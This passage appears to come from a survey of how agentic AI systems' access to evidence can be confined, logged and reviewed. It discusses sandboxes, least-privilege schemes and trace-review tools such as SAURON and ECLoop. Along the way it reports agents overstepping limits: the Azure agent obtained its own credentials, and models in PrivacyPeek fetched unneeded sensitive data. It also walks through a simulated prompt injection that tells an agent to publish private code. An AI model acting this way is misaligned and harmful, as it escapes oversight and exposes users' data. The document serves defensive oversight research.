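*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes RISE, which gives the agent a shell but confines it to a folder of selected documents. The agent fills the folder by using a search tool. For each search phrase, RISE adds the 1,000 best matches, as ranked by a keyword formula called BM25. The agent sees a preview of only ten, but it can search and read all of them with ordinary shell commands. The folder grows with each search and typically holds 8,000 to 10,000 files by the time the agent finishes a question.

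RISE also prepares each document in advance. A model writes a table of contents with line numbers, at a cost of about $0.0014 per document, and leaves the text unchanged. In one run, the question described the people thanked in a paper. The table of contents listed the acknowledgements at lines 259 to 265, so the agent read those lines instead of the whole paper.

The table compares RISE with an open shell and ranked search on accuracy and cost per question. The comparison uses 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and the benchmark's collection of about 100,000 documents.

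| Model | RISE | Open shell | Ranked search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 78%, $0.38 | 60%, $0.52 | 73%, $0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78%, $0.28 | 78%, $1.10 | 68%, $0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68%, $0.05 | 71%, $0.20 | 65%, $0.06 |

With GPT-5.4 mini, RISE matched the open shell at about a quarter of the cost, even though the open shell was allowed three times as many model calls and more time. With MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the open shell ran out of time on 18 questions. All the runs used one laptop, so a faster machine might narrow that gap.

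RISE also gives a reviewer less to read. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent averaged 9.2 shell commands per question, compared with 90.3 for the open shell. If the harness records what is in the folder, the reviewer knows that the agent read nothing outside it, although that can still leave several thousand files the agent might have read.

The evidence for much larger collections is mixed. Zhuang and colleagues added 900,000 unrelated documents and tested the open shell at that size only with GPT-5.4 nano. The shell's score fell from 71% to 60%, and it ran out of time on 33 questions. With the same model, RISE without the tables of contents went from 64% to 65%, which put it only 5 points ahead. With GPT-5.4 mini, RISE rose from 77% to 81%. But *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports that when this last test was repeated with longer added documents, the score fell from 77% to 69%.

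The main risk is that the selection leaves out the decisive document. With GPT-5.4 mini, the folder contained on average 78.5% of the documents that held the evidence for a question, and with GPT-5.4 nano it contained 73.4%. Shell commands can't find the missing documents, so a pattern search that finds nothing shows only that the folder has no match, but the agent may wrongly conclude that the evidence doesn't exist.

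In the payments example, suppose an engineer had lowered the server's connection limit that morning and recorded the change in a note reading "reduce pool size". A search for "payment timeout" might not return that note. The agent can search again with other words, but it needs some reason to try them.

A larger folder doesn't necessarily help. When Zhuang and colleagues selected 10,000 documents per search phrase instead of 1,000, accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini fell from 77% to 75%. The system in *A New Role for Relevance* ranks documents by meaning and keeps the top 10,000, which included 95% to 97% of the key documents with GPT-5.4 mini. Its pattern searches scan the most relevant documents first, so useful matches are more likely to appear before the output limit is reached. The full version, which also ranks the matching lines, scored 84% on the original collection and 79% on the larger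 one. Even with this version, chance matches in the long documents added to the larger collection caused the agent's searches to hit fewer of the selected key documents.

RISE makes searching more efficient, but it would need changes to serve as an access limit. The agent can bring any document in the collection into the folder by searching for it, so the search tool would have to check permissions. The folder should also be read-only, because RISE fills it with hard links, which are extra names for the original files, and a command that edits a file in place could alter the original evidence.

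### Programs that can only call approved tools

A restricted program instead limits the tools but lets the agent combine them freely. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a program that runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The customer's application carries out the call and returns the result to the program, which then continues. Only the program's final output reaches the model.

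In the payments example, the agent might want to know when the server began to run out of database connections. It could write this program:

```
for minute in range(20):
    result = search_log(service="payments",
                        pattern="waiting for database connection",
                        start=f"14:{minute:02}",
                        end=f"14:{minute + 1:02}")
    print(f"14:{minute:02}", result.total)
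```

The program runs one query for each of the 20 minutes and prints 20 short lines. If the first seven counts are zero and the rest are not, the shortage began at about 14:07. With direct calls, the agent would have needed 20 separate requests, and every matching line returned would have entered its context.

The harness must log all 20 inner calls, and part of that log might look like this:

```
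4     14:22:05  agent-7  program p1  text=saved

4.1   14:22:05  p1  search_log v3
      service=payments  pattern="waiting for database connection"
      start=14:00  end=14:01
      outcome=empty  returned=0 of 0  sent_to=program

4.10  14:22:07  p1  search_log v3
      service=payments  pattern="waiting for database connection"
      start=14:09  end=14:10
      outcome=truncated  returned=20 of 31  sent_to=program

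4.21  14:22:09  p1  finished
      output=20 lines  sent_to=model
```

Entry 4.10 shows a danger of this design. The truncation warning goes to the program, which can discard it. The program above prints `result.total`, which is 31. If it had counted the returned lines instead, it would have printed 20, and the model would have had no sign that anything was missing. The harness could prevent this by adding a list of truncated and failed calls to every program's output.

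The restriction works only if the program can reach outside itself solely through the tools it is given. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a runtime in which JavaScript programs have no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. Each tool call a program makes carries that program's identifier, so a log can group calls as in the example. But a developer can also give the program a shell as a tool, which would undo the restriction.

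A general language such as Python needs more protection. The sandbox in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) checks code before running it and rejects any that imports forbidden libraries. It also restricts file access and system calls while the code runs, and limits the code's running time and output.

Data can also outlast the program that fetched it. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a set-up in which tool results stay in the program's variables from one turn to the next, so a later program can print evidence from an earlier one without making a new call. A reviewer who checks only the calls just before a conclusion would miss where the evidence came from. OpenAI avoids this by starting every program in a fresh runtime.

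A log of inner calls can show when an agent has read too much. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had ten models complete 1,182 personal-assistant tasks by writing short Python programs. The programs could reach files only through the provided tools, so every access was logged. When a task needed particular fields, the agent could request just those or every field with `fields="*"`, and the logged argument showed which it chose.

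Every model obtained sensitive data that its tasks didn't require. The rate ranged from 6.77% of tasks for Llama 3.2 3B to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4, and was 20.56% for GPT-5.1. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the results show that restricting an agent to approved tools doesn't by itself limit it to the data it needs, because an approved tool may offer more than the task requires.

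Restricted programs are most useful when the agent can plan its queries in advance. Anthropic reports that such programs cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On another benchmark, where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, they raised costs by about 8%. OpenAI recommends direct calls when each result should influence the next decision, as it should in much investigative work. Programs also can't run a query that the catalogue lacks.

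### A frozen copy of the evidence

An agent can't damage a live system by running commands on a copy. A copy also keeps the evidence unchanged, so a reviewer can repeat a query later and get the same result.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark of 754 cases that uses frozen evidence to test agents that diagnose cloud failures. They introduced faults into two running systems and confirmed that each fault had the intended effect. They then ran 12 diagnostic tools in advance with the arguments an agent might plausibly use, and saved the responses, an average of 599 per case for the smaller system and 1,708 for the larger one. When an agent calls a tool, the interface returns the saved response, so every agent that investigates a case gets the same answers to the same queries.

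This design makes an investigation repeatable but doesn't give the agent the freedom of a shell. The agent can use only the 12 typed tools and has no direct access to the saved data. A query that nobody ran in advance returns an error or an empty result. In a real investigation, the interface would need a distinct message for data that isn't in the saved copy.

To recover the power of a shell, the builder has to copy the actual files and let the agent run any command on the copies. The test environment in *SABER* (2026) is close to this. Its agents have a shell in a container with no network connection, and the log records each command, its output and any file changes it made. If an agent deletes a shared folder, for example, the deletion appears in the log and the damage stays in the container. Such a log doesn't list the files that a command only read, but if the harness keeps the original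 copy, a reviewer can rerun the command and trace which files it reads.

Whoever makes the copy must decide what to include, which creates the same risk as the selection in RISE. Wang and colleagues could check that each case contained all the evidence needed for its diagnosis because they had caused the fault themselves, but nobody can check this when the cause is unknown. Their copies also hold logs and measurements only from around the time of the fault, so a slow change that began a week earlier might not appear.

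A copy also doesn't show the system's current state. In the payments example, the agent could safely run any command on a copy of the log, but it would still need a live query to check for open payments before a restart.

### A free agent in a sealed machine

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent engineers accept that narrow permissions and human approval help, but call restriction "only half the answer". A useful agent has to gather evidence, choose tools and act on what it finds. If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system.

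The engineers also assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, because of either a poisoned log entry or its own mistake. The agent can bypass any control it can inspect or change, as they found when it obtained its own GitHub credentials. So they took an approach they summarise as "The environment is the policy" and moved the controls out of the agent's reach.

The model's reasoning and the harness run in a trusted service, while each agent's code and tools run in a separate small virtual machine. Each machine has its own kernel, which gives stronger separation than containers that share one. The agent can freely inspect files and start processes inside its machine, but it can't reach the harness, and a boundary outside the machine blocks all network traffic that isn't explicitly allowed.

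Blocking unknown addresses isn't enough to protect credentials, because a thief could send a stolen one to a site the agent has to reach, such as GitHub. The engineers therefore keep real credentials out of the machine. When the agent uploads code, for instance, the version-control program requests a credential as usual but receives a meaningless placeholder. A proxy outside the machine checks that the placeholder is unused and belongs to this call, destination and operation, so a stolen placeholder won't work anywhere else. The proxy then adds the real credential to the outgoing request.

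Microsoft's product documentation gives a slightly different account, in which a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the process that runs the tool. If so, the process may briefly hold a usable credential.

The agent can read without approval, but a person has to approve every change, and deletions are blocked. The engineers want to replace this rule with an independent guard that evaluates the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Restarting a test machine that has clearly stopped responding might go ahead automatically, while a restart based on a missing check would still need a person's approval.

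Microsoft admits that the design is unfinished, and the guard is the least settled part. Secrets can still enter the machine inside ordinary query results. The engineers also found that an outside tool server could expand what its tools do after they had approved it, and that the Model Context Protocol had no way to detect the change. They say they have closed that gap but give no test results for the design as a whole.

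The more important limitation for a reviewer is that the system keeps an incomplete record. Microsoft says that it logs the method, address, duration and status of every outbound call, and keeps the agent's conversations until someone deletes them. It never stores raw query results, which it discards when the conversation ends or the harness shortens the context. This avoids making a second copy of sensitive data, but a reviewer may see that the agent contacted the log service at 14:21 and got a successful response without having a copy of the lines it returned. Many services also take the query in the body of the request, so the address alone may not show what the agent asked for.

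### Access that widens on request

Another approach is to start with narrow access and let the agent ask for more. Azure SRE Agent does this when it lacks permission for an operation. The user can approve the operation, which then runs with the user's own credentials.

In their October 2026 paper, Parkinson and colleagues propose a more systematic version called elastic least privilege. The agent always holds a small amount of access, called its baseline. It can borrow more for a limited period, and the extra access uses up a budget that refills over time. A separate program, the issuer, grants and withdraws the access, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

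| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What access the agent always has | The agent's owner |
| The most access it can borrow | The agent's owner |
| Which combinations of access nobody may grant | The organisation's security team |
| Requests within these limits that the budget covers | The issuer, by fixed rules |
| Requests within these limits that the budget doesn't cover | The agent's owner, case by case |

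For example, the security team might forbid an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel, known as the lethal trifecta. The issuer counts these properties over the whole session, even if the agent has since given up the access that introduced them.

Extra access costs more as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If an agent holds extra permissions with weights *w*, the basic cost per minute is

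Σ*w* / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Repeated requests add a further penalty.

Suppose an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input. The session now has one of the three properties that are forbidden in combination, so φ is 1/3, and borrowing read access to public code uses 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5, units of budget a minute. Adding write access to that code would open an outside channel and raise φ to 2/3. Read and write access together would then use (1 + 3) / (1 − 2/3), or 12, units a minute. The issuer refuses any request that would complete the combination, however much budget the agent has left.

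Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a simulated attack. A comment in a public repository tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it, and the agent requests access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5. When the agent tries to publish the code, the issuer refuses. The remaining budget is too small for a ninth repository, so the owner receives a single request that eventually covers 22 repositories, which looks odd for a task that only involves summarising comments. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws access to all eight.

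The simulation uses numbers that the researchers chose to make the behaviour visible, so it isn't evidence that the scheme works in practice. It also shows a weakness in using the scheme for investigations, because the agent could still read eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The budget counts how long the agent holds access, but an agent can copy a whole log in seconds. The researchers accept this, and suggest that access whose misuse can't be undone should need approval each time or be forbidden.

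The scheme's record of requests may be its most useful feature for an investigating agent. A reviewer could see that the agent borrowed access to the database log at 14:25 and compare that with what it was trying to find out then. Under the proposal, if agents borrow the same access in most investigations, an audit would suggest that the owner add it to the baseline. A catalogue could grow in the same way, with new queries for evidence that agents keep requesting. But this record shows only what the agent could have read, so the harness would still have to log each query.

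The scheme also relies on the owner to judge unusual requests carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Combining related requests should reduce the number of prompts, but nobody has tested whether owners would then examine each prompt more closely.

### Isolation and bounded queries

Mak and colleagues recommend a shell for organisations that can isolate the agent's code, and restricted programs for those whose security or compliance rules require a fixed list of tools. The advice is reasonable if the main concerns are quality, cost and damage, but it doesn't address whether anyone can later establish what evidence the agent used.

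Isolation mainly limits what leaves the agent's machine and what the agent can harm, while bounded queries limit and record what enters its context. Suppose the agent opens the payments debug log, which contains card numbers. Isolation can stop it from sending the numbers to an unknown website, but the agent may still quote one in its report, which leaves through an approved channel. Azure's agent similarly repeated a customer's secret in its findings. A query interface could have withheld the log or removed the card numbers before the model saw them.

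Isolation also doesn't automatically record which evidence the agent read. A reviewer may know which machine the agent used and which services it contacted, but not which of 10,000 files it opened. Operating system tracing can provide much of this information for local files, but someone has to set it up and keep the results.

Bounded queries need isolation too if the agent can run its own code. If that code could reach the data another way, the query log could be incomplete with no sign that anything was missing.

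A builder can keep the power of a shell by giving the agent one in a sealed machine that starts with no evidence on it. The agent would request evidence through logged queries, save the results as files, and analyse them with any shell commands. The caps could be higher than usual, because the results would go into files rather than directly into the model's context. The query log would show everything that entered the machine, and the shell log would show the output that reached the model. A reviewer might still have to read code to see how the agent produced that output from the evidence. The tests that gave agents both Bash and typed tools don't show how well this would work, because the shell could also reach the services directly on the software-company tasks.

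## How do reviewers check what the agent saw before it acted?

A reviewer compares an action with the evidence the agent had already received, to judge whether that evidence justified the action, regardless of how it turned out. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. Suppose the agent looks up charge C1 and then refunds charge C2. The amounts match, C2 is a duplicate, and the refund goes through. But the agent never looked at C2, so nothing it had seen supported that refund.

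The reviewer checks the retrieval trace, a time-ordered record of each query the agent made and what it got back. The trace shows what information the agent had but, as Lin and colleagues note, not which parts the model relied on.

### A review in four steps

The reviewer first establishes when the harness carried out the agent's action. Anything the agent learned later can't have justified the action, even if it proves the agent right. When an agent runs several calls at once, the reviewer goes by when each query's result came back, because the agent may have sent a query before acting and received the answer afterwards.

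The reviewer then collects every result returned before that moment, including errors, refusals and truncated results, along with facts from the user's request and anything the harness loaded from memory. Microsoft's agent relied on a remembered case when it wrongly deallocated a virtual machine, and a reviewer who read only the queries from that run could have missed that case.

Next comes a list of the claims that justify the action. Some appear in the agent's stated reason. Others follow from the action itself, whether or not the agent mentioned them. A refund, for instance, requires that this charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Lin and colleagues write R(a) for the set of facts that an action *a* requires, and define support as follows:

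Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

One missing fact therefore leaves the action unsupported, however strong the evidence for the rest.

Last, reviewers check whether the results support each claim, whether they are recent enough, and whether the agent looked where contrary evidence would be. The results support a claim if they establish it for the exact target of the action. The lookup of C1 did not do this for C2.

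Whether evidence is still fresh depends on how quickly the underlying fact can change. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to delete temporary output. According to its memory, the folder `/work/run/latest` is disposable. That may have been true once, but the path could since have become a link to shared results, and deleting those would destroy other people's work. The agent has a recent directory listing, but the listing doesn't show whether the path is a link, so the old assumption remains unchecked.

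Checking for contrary evidence is harder because the reviewer has to think of results that may not be in the trace. One method is to name the best rival to the agent's explanation and ask which query's results could have supported it. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method in a system that diagnoses failures. For each possible explanation, the system writes claims that help distinguish it from the others. Its agents then mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence, and an explanation's score is the number of supporting assessments minus the number of contradicting ones.

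On 66 real incidents, the system scored 50.5 for investigation quality and 57.7 for answer quality, compared with 44.0 and 51.0 for a matched version without this machinery. It reached a conclusion in slightly fewer cases, 62 instead of 65, which is reasonable if the evidence didn't justify one.

The trace can help show how an agent missed contrary evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) separates cases in which the agent never retrieved the opposing document, retrieved it but didn't open it, or opened it and still answered wrongly. Better search might fix the first failure but wouldn't fix the last. An agent may also fail to retrieve contrary evidence because of bias in what it chooses to test. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this form of confirmation bias, which occurs before the model has anything to interpret.

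### Reviewing the payments restart

In the payments example, the agent found that all 50 of the server's database connections were in use. It also found that no payments were open at 14:21:40. Suppose an engineer takes until 14:26 to approve the restart, and the agent then reads the newest part of the log and restarts the server.

```
4  14:26:05  agent-7  read_log v3
   service=payments  start=14:25:30  end=14:26:00
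   outcome=complete  returned=38 of 38  lines=50305-50342
   reads left=42

5  14:26:30  agent-7  restart_service v2
   service=payments  approval=engineer-3
   outcome=started
```

The agent acted at 14:26:30, after four results had come back. The reviewer opens the lines that entry 4 points to and finds nine timeouts, all reading "waiting for database connection, 50 of 50 in use". The decision to restart depends on three claims.

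| Claim | Best evidence before the restart | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The server still has no free database connections | Entry 4, which covers the half minute up to 14:26:00 | Passes |
| The card network isn't causing the current failures | Entry 4, a complete result with no card network timeouts | Passes |
| No payment is in progress | Entry 3, an empty list from 14:21:40 | Fails on freshness |

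The second claim passes because the agent checked the log where contrary evidence would appear. If the card network were still failing, its timeouts should show up there, as they did at 14:00. The agent read every line in a half-minute window of the log, though a cautious reviewer might want a longer window.

The third claim was well supported at 14:21:40. The list was 4 minutes and 50 seconds old by the time of the restart, and a customer can start a payment at any moment. The agent had 42 reads left and could have repeated the query. This finding holds even if the restart interrupted nobody. It also weakens the diagnosis, because the agent had inferred from the empty list that nothing was using the 50 connections.

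### Right answers without the evidence

Reviews like this would probably find many gaps. In Cloud-OpsBench, the benchmark of frozen cloud failures, Wang and colleagues recorded which facts an agent must establish to justify each diagnosis. They allowed for different routes to the same conclusion. In one case, a service can't find the programs behind it because the label it looks for doesn't match theirs. The required evidence is

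M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

Here M₁ is the observation that the service has nothing to connect to, M₂ is the label the service looks for, M₃ is the label the programs carry, and M₄ is a configuration file that contains both labels. An agent needs to see both labels, either by reading the file or by looking them up separately.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on the smaller system and 29.4% on the larger one. It had complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in only 3.9% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

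An overly strict annotation scheme could have produced these figures, so Wang and colleagues read 100 of the correct but incomplete investigations, drawn from three models. In 73% of them, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22%, it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one explanation. Only 5% had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators hadn't listed.

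One agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port for its database. It had seen that the service was set to port 34001 and confirmed that nothing answered there. But it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306, and a database that had stopped running could also have refused the connection.

How much such a gap matters depends on how the evidence will be used. An engineer may need only an error message to know which service to look at, but an agent that is about to correct the port needs the right port number.

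The harness also affects how complete the evidence is. Two agent designs using the same model, GLM-5.1, each diagnosed 84% of the smaller system's cases correctly, but one collected complete evidence in 68% of cases and the other in 81%, so a reviewer couldn't have ranked them from their answers.

Lin and colleagues found a larger gap when agents had to act. They wrote 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare, and ran five models, each in two harnesses. To score each run without using a model, their code replays it and records every fact the agent established, along with the fact's source and the item it describes.

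Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code correctly judged 97.7% of proposed actions when it only had to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence and carry out one action itself, it met every requirement in 60.3% of cases, and the best combination of model and harness reached 61.1%. The 97.7% and 60.3% figures come from different sets of cases, so the drop between them is approximate. Agents usually carried out single actions reliably once they had the required evidence. Many failures came earlier, when agents stopped investigating too soon or acted before establishing what they needed.

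### Claims and receipts in SAURON

SAURON automates much of this review. Sanayei and colleagues split the work so that the investigator, the model that looks for evidence, doesn't make the final decision on its findings. The investigator searches the run and the saved data through size-limited queries, then submits each finding as a triple (*x*, *t*, *ℓ*), where *x* is the claim, *t* is the type of evidence and *ℓ* is the locator. For example, the claim might be that the house-fund goal is $20,000, with "stored value" as the type and `budget.house_fund.goal` as the locator.

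A separate verifier uses the locator to fetch the source again. If the claim states an exact value, ordinary code compares that value with the source. If the claim needs interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases, a model checks it and receives only the claim and the cited text. Withholding the investigator's reasoning should make the model harder to sway.

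If the verifier can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim. This happened to a claim that the assistant had emailed the report. The investigator receives the reason and can submit a revised claim, while the rejected one stays in the record.

In the household-finance case, the investigator submits two Amazon totals, $1,147 from the saved report and $1,832.48 from the retrieved account data, each with a locator. The verifier confirms both. The investigator then proposes that the assistant failed the criterion "The saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data".

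Another component, the finalizer, accepts a proposed verdict only if verified claims support it. Here the two figures conflict, so it accepts the verdict of failure and writes a receipt listing both claims and their locators. Anyone who doubts the verdict can check the two locations instead of reading all 51 events.

SAURON can also check the order of events. A claim that one event came before another must cite exactly two events, and code compares their positions. This is how SAURON confirms that the assistant consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total. If a criterion contains a word such as "all" or "every", the cited claims must cover the whole set.

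These checks mainly test whether the saved data supports what the agent did. The investigator is instructed to look for conflicts between the run and the saved data, but nothing requires it to check whether a result was too old to act on. Someone would have to write a criterion for that.

### How accurate the automated review is

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 criteria. Two people independently graded every criterion and agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the checker's failure verdicts that the graders agreed with) and recall (the share of the failures found by the graders that the checker also found).

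F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low for a checker that fails everything, because its precision is poor, and for one that fails only the obvious cases, because its recall is poor. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON had an F1 of 0.96. The strongest rival, Gandalf, scored 0.92 and cost more to run. SAURON wrongly failed 44 criteria and wrongly passed 21, while Gandalf wrongly failed 78 and wrongly passed 43.

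Gandalf inspects the saved data but not the trace. It trailed SAURON by more on the 411 criteria about how the assistant had worked, scoring 0.90 to SAURON's 0.97.

In 48 of its 65 errors, SAURON interpreted the wording of a criterion more strictly than the graders did. For example, it failed a report that said only "next billing May 22" because the criterion required the date to be given as May 22, 2026. Only three of the errors were disagreements about what the evidence showed.

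A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each consisting of one run with a planted fault and one clean control. To plant the faults, the researchers deleted a value that a tool had reported saving, removed a tool call, or added a false claim to the assistant's reply. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls. Even with the full trace, Gandalf caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

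SAURON did worst on the kind of fault that matters most for judging what an agent saw before it acted, in which the researchers moved a tool call to after the assistant's final reply. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.69 for these faults and at least 0.90 for the other twelve kinds. A simpler judge that read the whole trace at once scored a perfect 1.00. A reviewer who uses SAURON should probably compare the timestamps separately, which takes very little code.

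The researchers also removed parts of SAURON to measure what each contributed, using a smaller set of 860 decisions.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost compared with full SAURON |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | The same |
| Whole trace in the model's context, without trace queries | +0.01 | 3.03 times |
| No verification of claims | −0.03 | 0.60 times |

Access to the trace mattered far more than how SAURON read it. Bounded queries cut the cost by two-thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. Verifying claims had a modest effect on accuracy, but without it the receipts would list unchecked claims.

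All the runs in these tests came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, working as a personal assistant, so the scores may not carry over to other agents or other work. In a separate test on 148 traces of different agents doing research and coding, SAURON located 73% of the known errors in the research traces and 43% in the coding traces. It did better than both methods it was compared with but cost two to three times as much, because looking for every possible kind of error means reading most of the trace.

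### Reading the machine as well as the record

An agent's record can look harmless even when its action did damage. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) built a model judge with read-only tools for inspecting the environment an agent leaves behind. They compared it with a judge that saw only the agent's record and a judge that had both sources, using the same model and definition of harm for all three. They also counted how many harms they would catch if they ran the two single-source judges separately and accepted a report of harm from either.

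| Evidence | File tasks, 44 harms | Browser tasks, 22 harms | Desktop tasks, 61 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 68% | 23% | 67% |
| Environment only | 89% | 95% | 64% |
| One judge with both | 91% | 91% | 69% |
| Two separate judges | 93% | 95% | 77% |

The record and the environment each lack some evidence that the other contains. In one browser task, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's. The record showed only that it had saved a card, but the browser's stored data showed the substitution. In a file task, the judge that inspected the environment couldn't tell whether a file had been deleted or had never existed, although the record contained the deletion command.

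Giving one judge both sources seems to have made it less thorough. On the 150 desktop runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the judge that saw only the environment. It apparently checked less because it already had an account of what had happened. SAURON also gives one investigator both sources, and its requirement that claims be verified may guard against this, but neither study tests that.

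Using separate judges increased the number of false alarms on harmless desktop runs from 6 to 15 out of 86. The samples are small, and the last two rows of the table differ by only one or two cases on the file and browser tasks.

Reviewers need the trace to check what the agent saw before it acted, because the machine's state shows what the action did but not what the agent had read. The machine's state is more useful for checking whether the agent's claims were true, though the agent may have made a true claim without having grounds for it.

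Reviewers can also be influenced by what others tell them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a false note from an apparent authority before they checked an agent's work. The note had no bearing on the right verdict, but it overturned up to 40% of otherwise correct verdicts, even though the judges collected decisive evidence. Some verified the facts, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. It therefore seems sensible to test the agent's claims before reading its explanation or anyone's earlier verdict.

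### Maps from claims to evidence

A human reviewer usually starts from a conclusion and works backwards, which is slow in a chronological log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns the record of a session into a graph. Ordinary code extracts the original records of messages, tool calls and results, which form the graph's lowest layer. A model then groups these records into pieces of work, such as one command and its output, and groups those pieces into phases, such as inspection or validation.

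Each link between items has a type. A `supports` link runs from a piece of evidence to the claim it justifies, and a `checked_by` link runs from a change to the test that checked it. Other links record which files a step used or produced. The reviewer can follow the links from a final claim back to a table or a test result and open the original record.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a session in which a coding agent added a route-finding function to a software library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and ran a second test. All of this ends up as one function in the finished code, but the graph records the stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which behaviour instead of relying on a general statement that the tests passed.

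The groups and links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong, so the tool keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues present two such sessions but don't measure whether reviewers work faster or make fewer mistakes. Like the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, a graph might make reviewers faster without making them more accurate.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents' systems record claims from the start, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later. Suppose an agent's draft paper claims a 4.2-point gain in accuracy for its new method, when the logged results support only a smaller one. The claim would have its own entry, linked to the exact row and value it cites, and a checker would add a separate entry marking it unsupported. A reviewer could then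 look up every unsupported claim in a report. If new evidence later overturns a claim, the system adds another entry and keeps the old ones, so a reviewer judging past conduct can see what the evidence looked like at the time.

### Checking the evidence before the action

A review afterwards can't undo a restart, so a harness could make some of the same checks before it carries out the call, and hold the action if evidence is missing.

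Microsoft's unfinished guard for Azure SRE Agent is meant to assess an operation, its target and the evidence for it, including whether that evidence is current and corroborated. In the virtual machine incident, it should have found that only three of the five safety checks had finished.

A more limited check already works for coding agents. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, which sits between the agent and the code it is repairing. At the start of a task, a model reads the problem report and lists what the agent should observe before each kind of change. For example, the agent might have to look at every function that calls the one it wants to edit. ECLoop finds those functions in the code. It drops any requirement it can't turn into a definite check.

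The agent can read and search freely. When it tries to edit a file or submit its work, ECLoop uses ordinary code to compare the conditions with the trace. If the agent hasn't opened one of the calling functions, ECLoop holds the edit and reports what is missing. Only recorded events count, so the agent can't satisfy a condition by saying that it looked.

ECLoop raised the share of 500 software repair tasks solved at the first attempt by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two harnesses. In one harness, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 56.2% to 68.0%. Token use fell slightly, probably because the agents wasted less effort on unsupported changes. Collecting evidence first can therefore improve an agent's work as well as the record of what it saw. But ECLoop can only confirm that the agent opened the code, not that it understood it. It also limits how often it will hold an action,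 so an agent may still act without the required evidence.

A check before the action must rely on conditions that a person or model wrote in advance. Such checks work better for support and freshness than for contrary evidence, because a later reviewer can think of a rival explanation that nobody had considered at the time. A failed check needn't block the agent completely. In the *SafeCommit* example, the agent could look up whether the path is a link, move the folder somewhere recoverable instead of deleting it, or ask a person.

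For the payments server, the harness could block `restart_service` unless `list_open_payments` had returned a complete, empty list within the previous ten seconds. It would have blocked the restart at 14:26:30, and the agent could have repeated the query and restarted the server moments later if the list was still empty. The rule would not protect a customer whose refund was in progress, because the list covers only payments and the rule's author hadn't thought of refunds.

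## What can a retrieval trace fail to show?

A reviewer who judges an action from a retrieval trace relies on three assumptions that can each be wrong: that the returned text reached the model and affected its decision, that the trace leaves out nothing relevant, and that nobody has changed the trace since it was recorded.

### Results that never reached the model

A query interface may log a complete result that another part of the harness then shortens before the model reads it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, using an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Over 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window.

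The harness wrote each result as named fields in a fixed order and cut everything past a fixed length, so fields near the end were lost. Among the results it cut, one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in only 4.7%. On a recording from a production system, the agent requested a listing of 33,370 characters, but the limit was 6,000. The model would have received 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which held the evidence about the faulty service.

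Sehgal and colleagues could measure the loss because their transcripts stored both the full result and the text sent to the model. A reviewer with only the full result would think the agent had seen all 128 records, and one with only the shortened text couldn't tell what the agent had missed.

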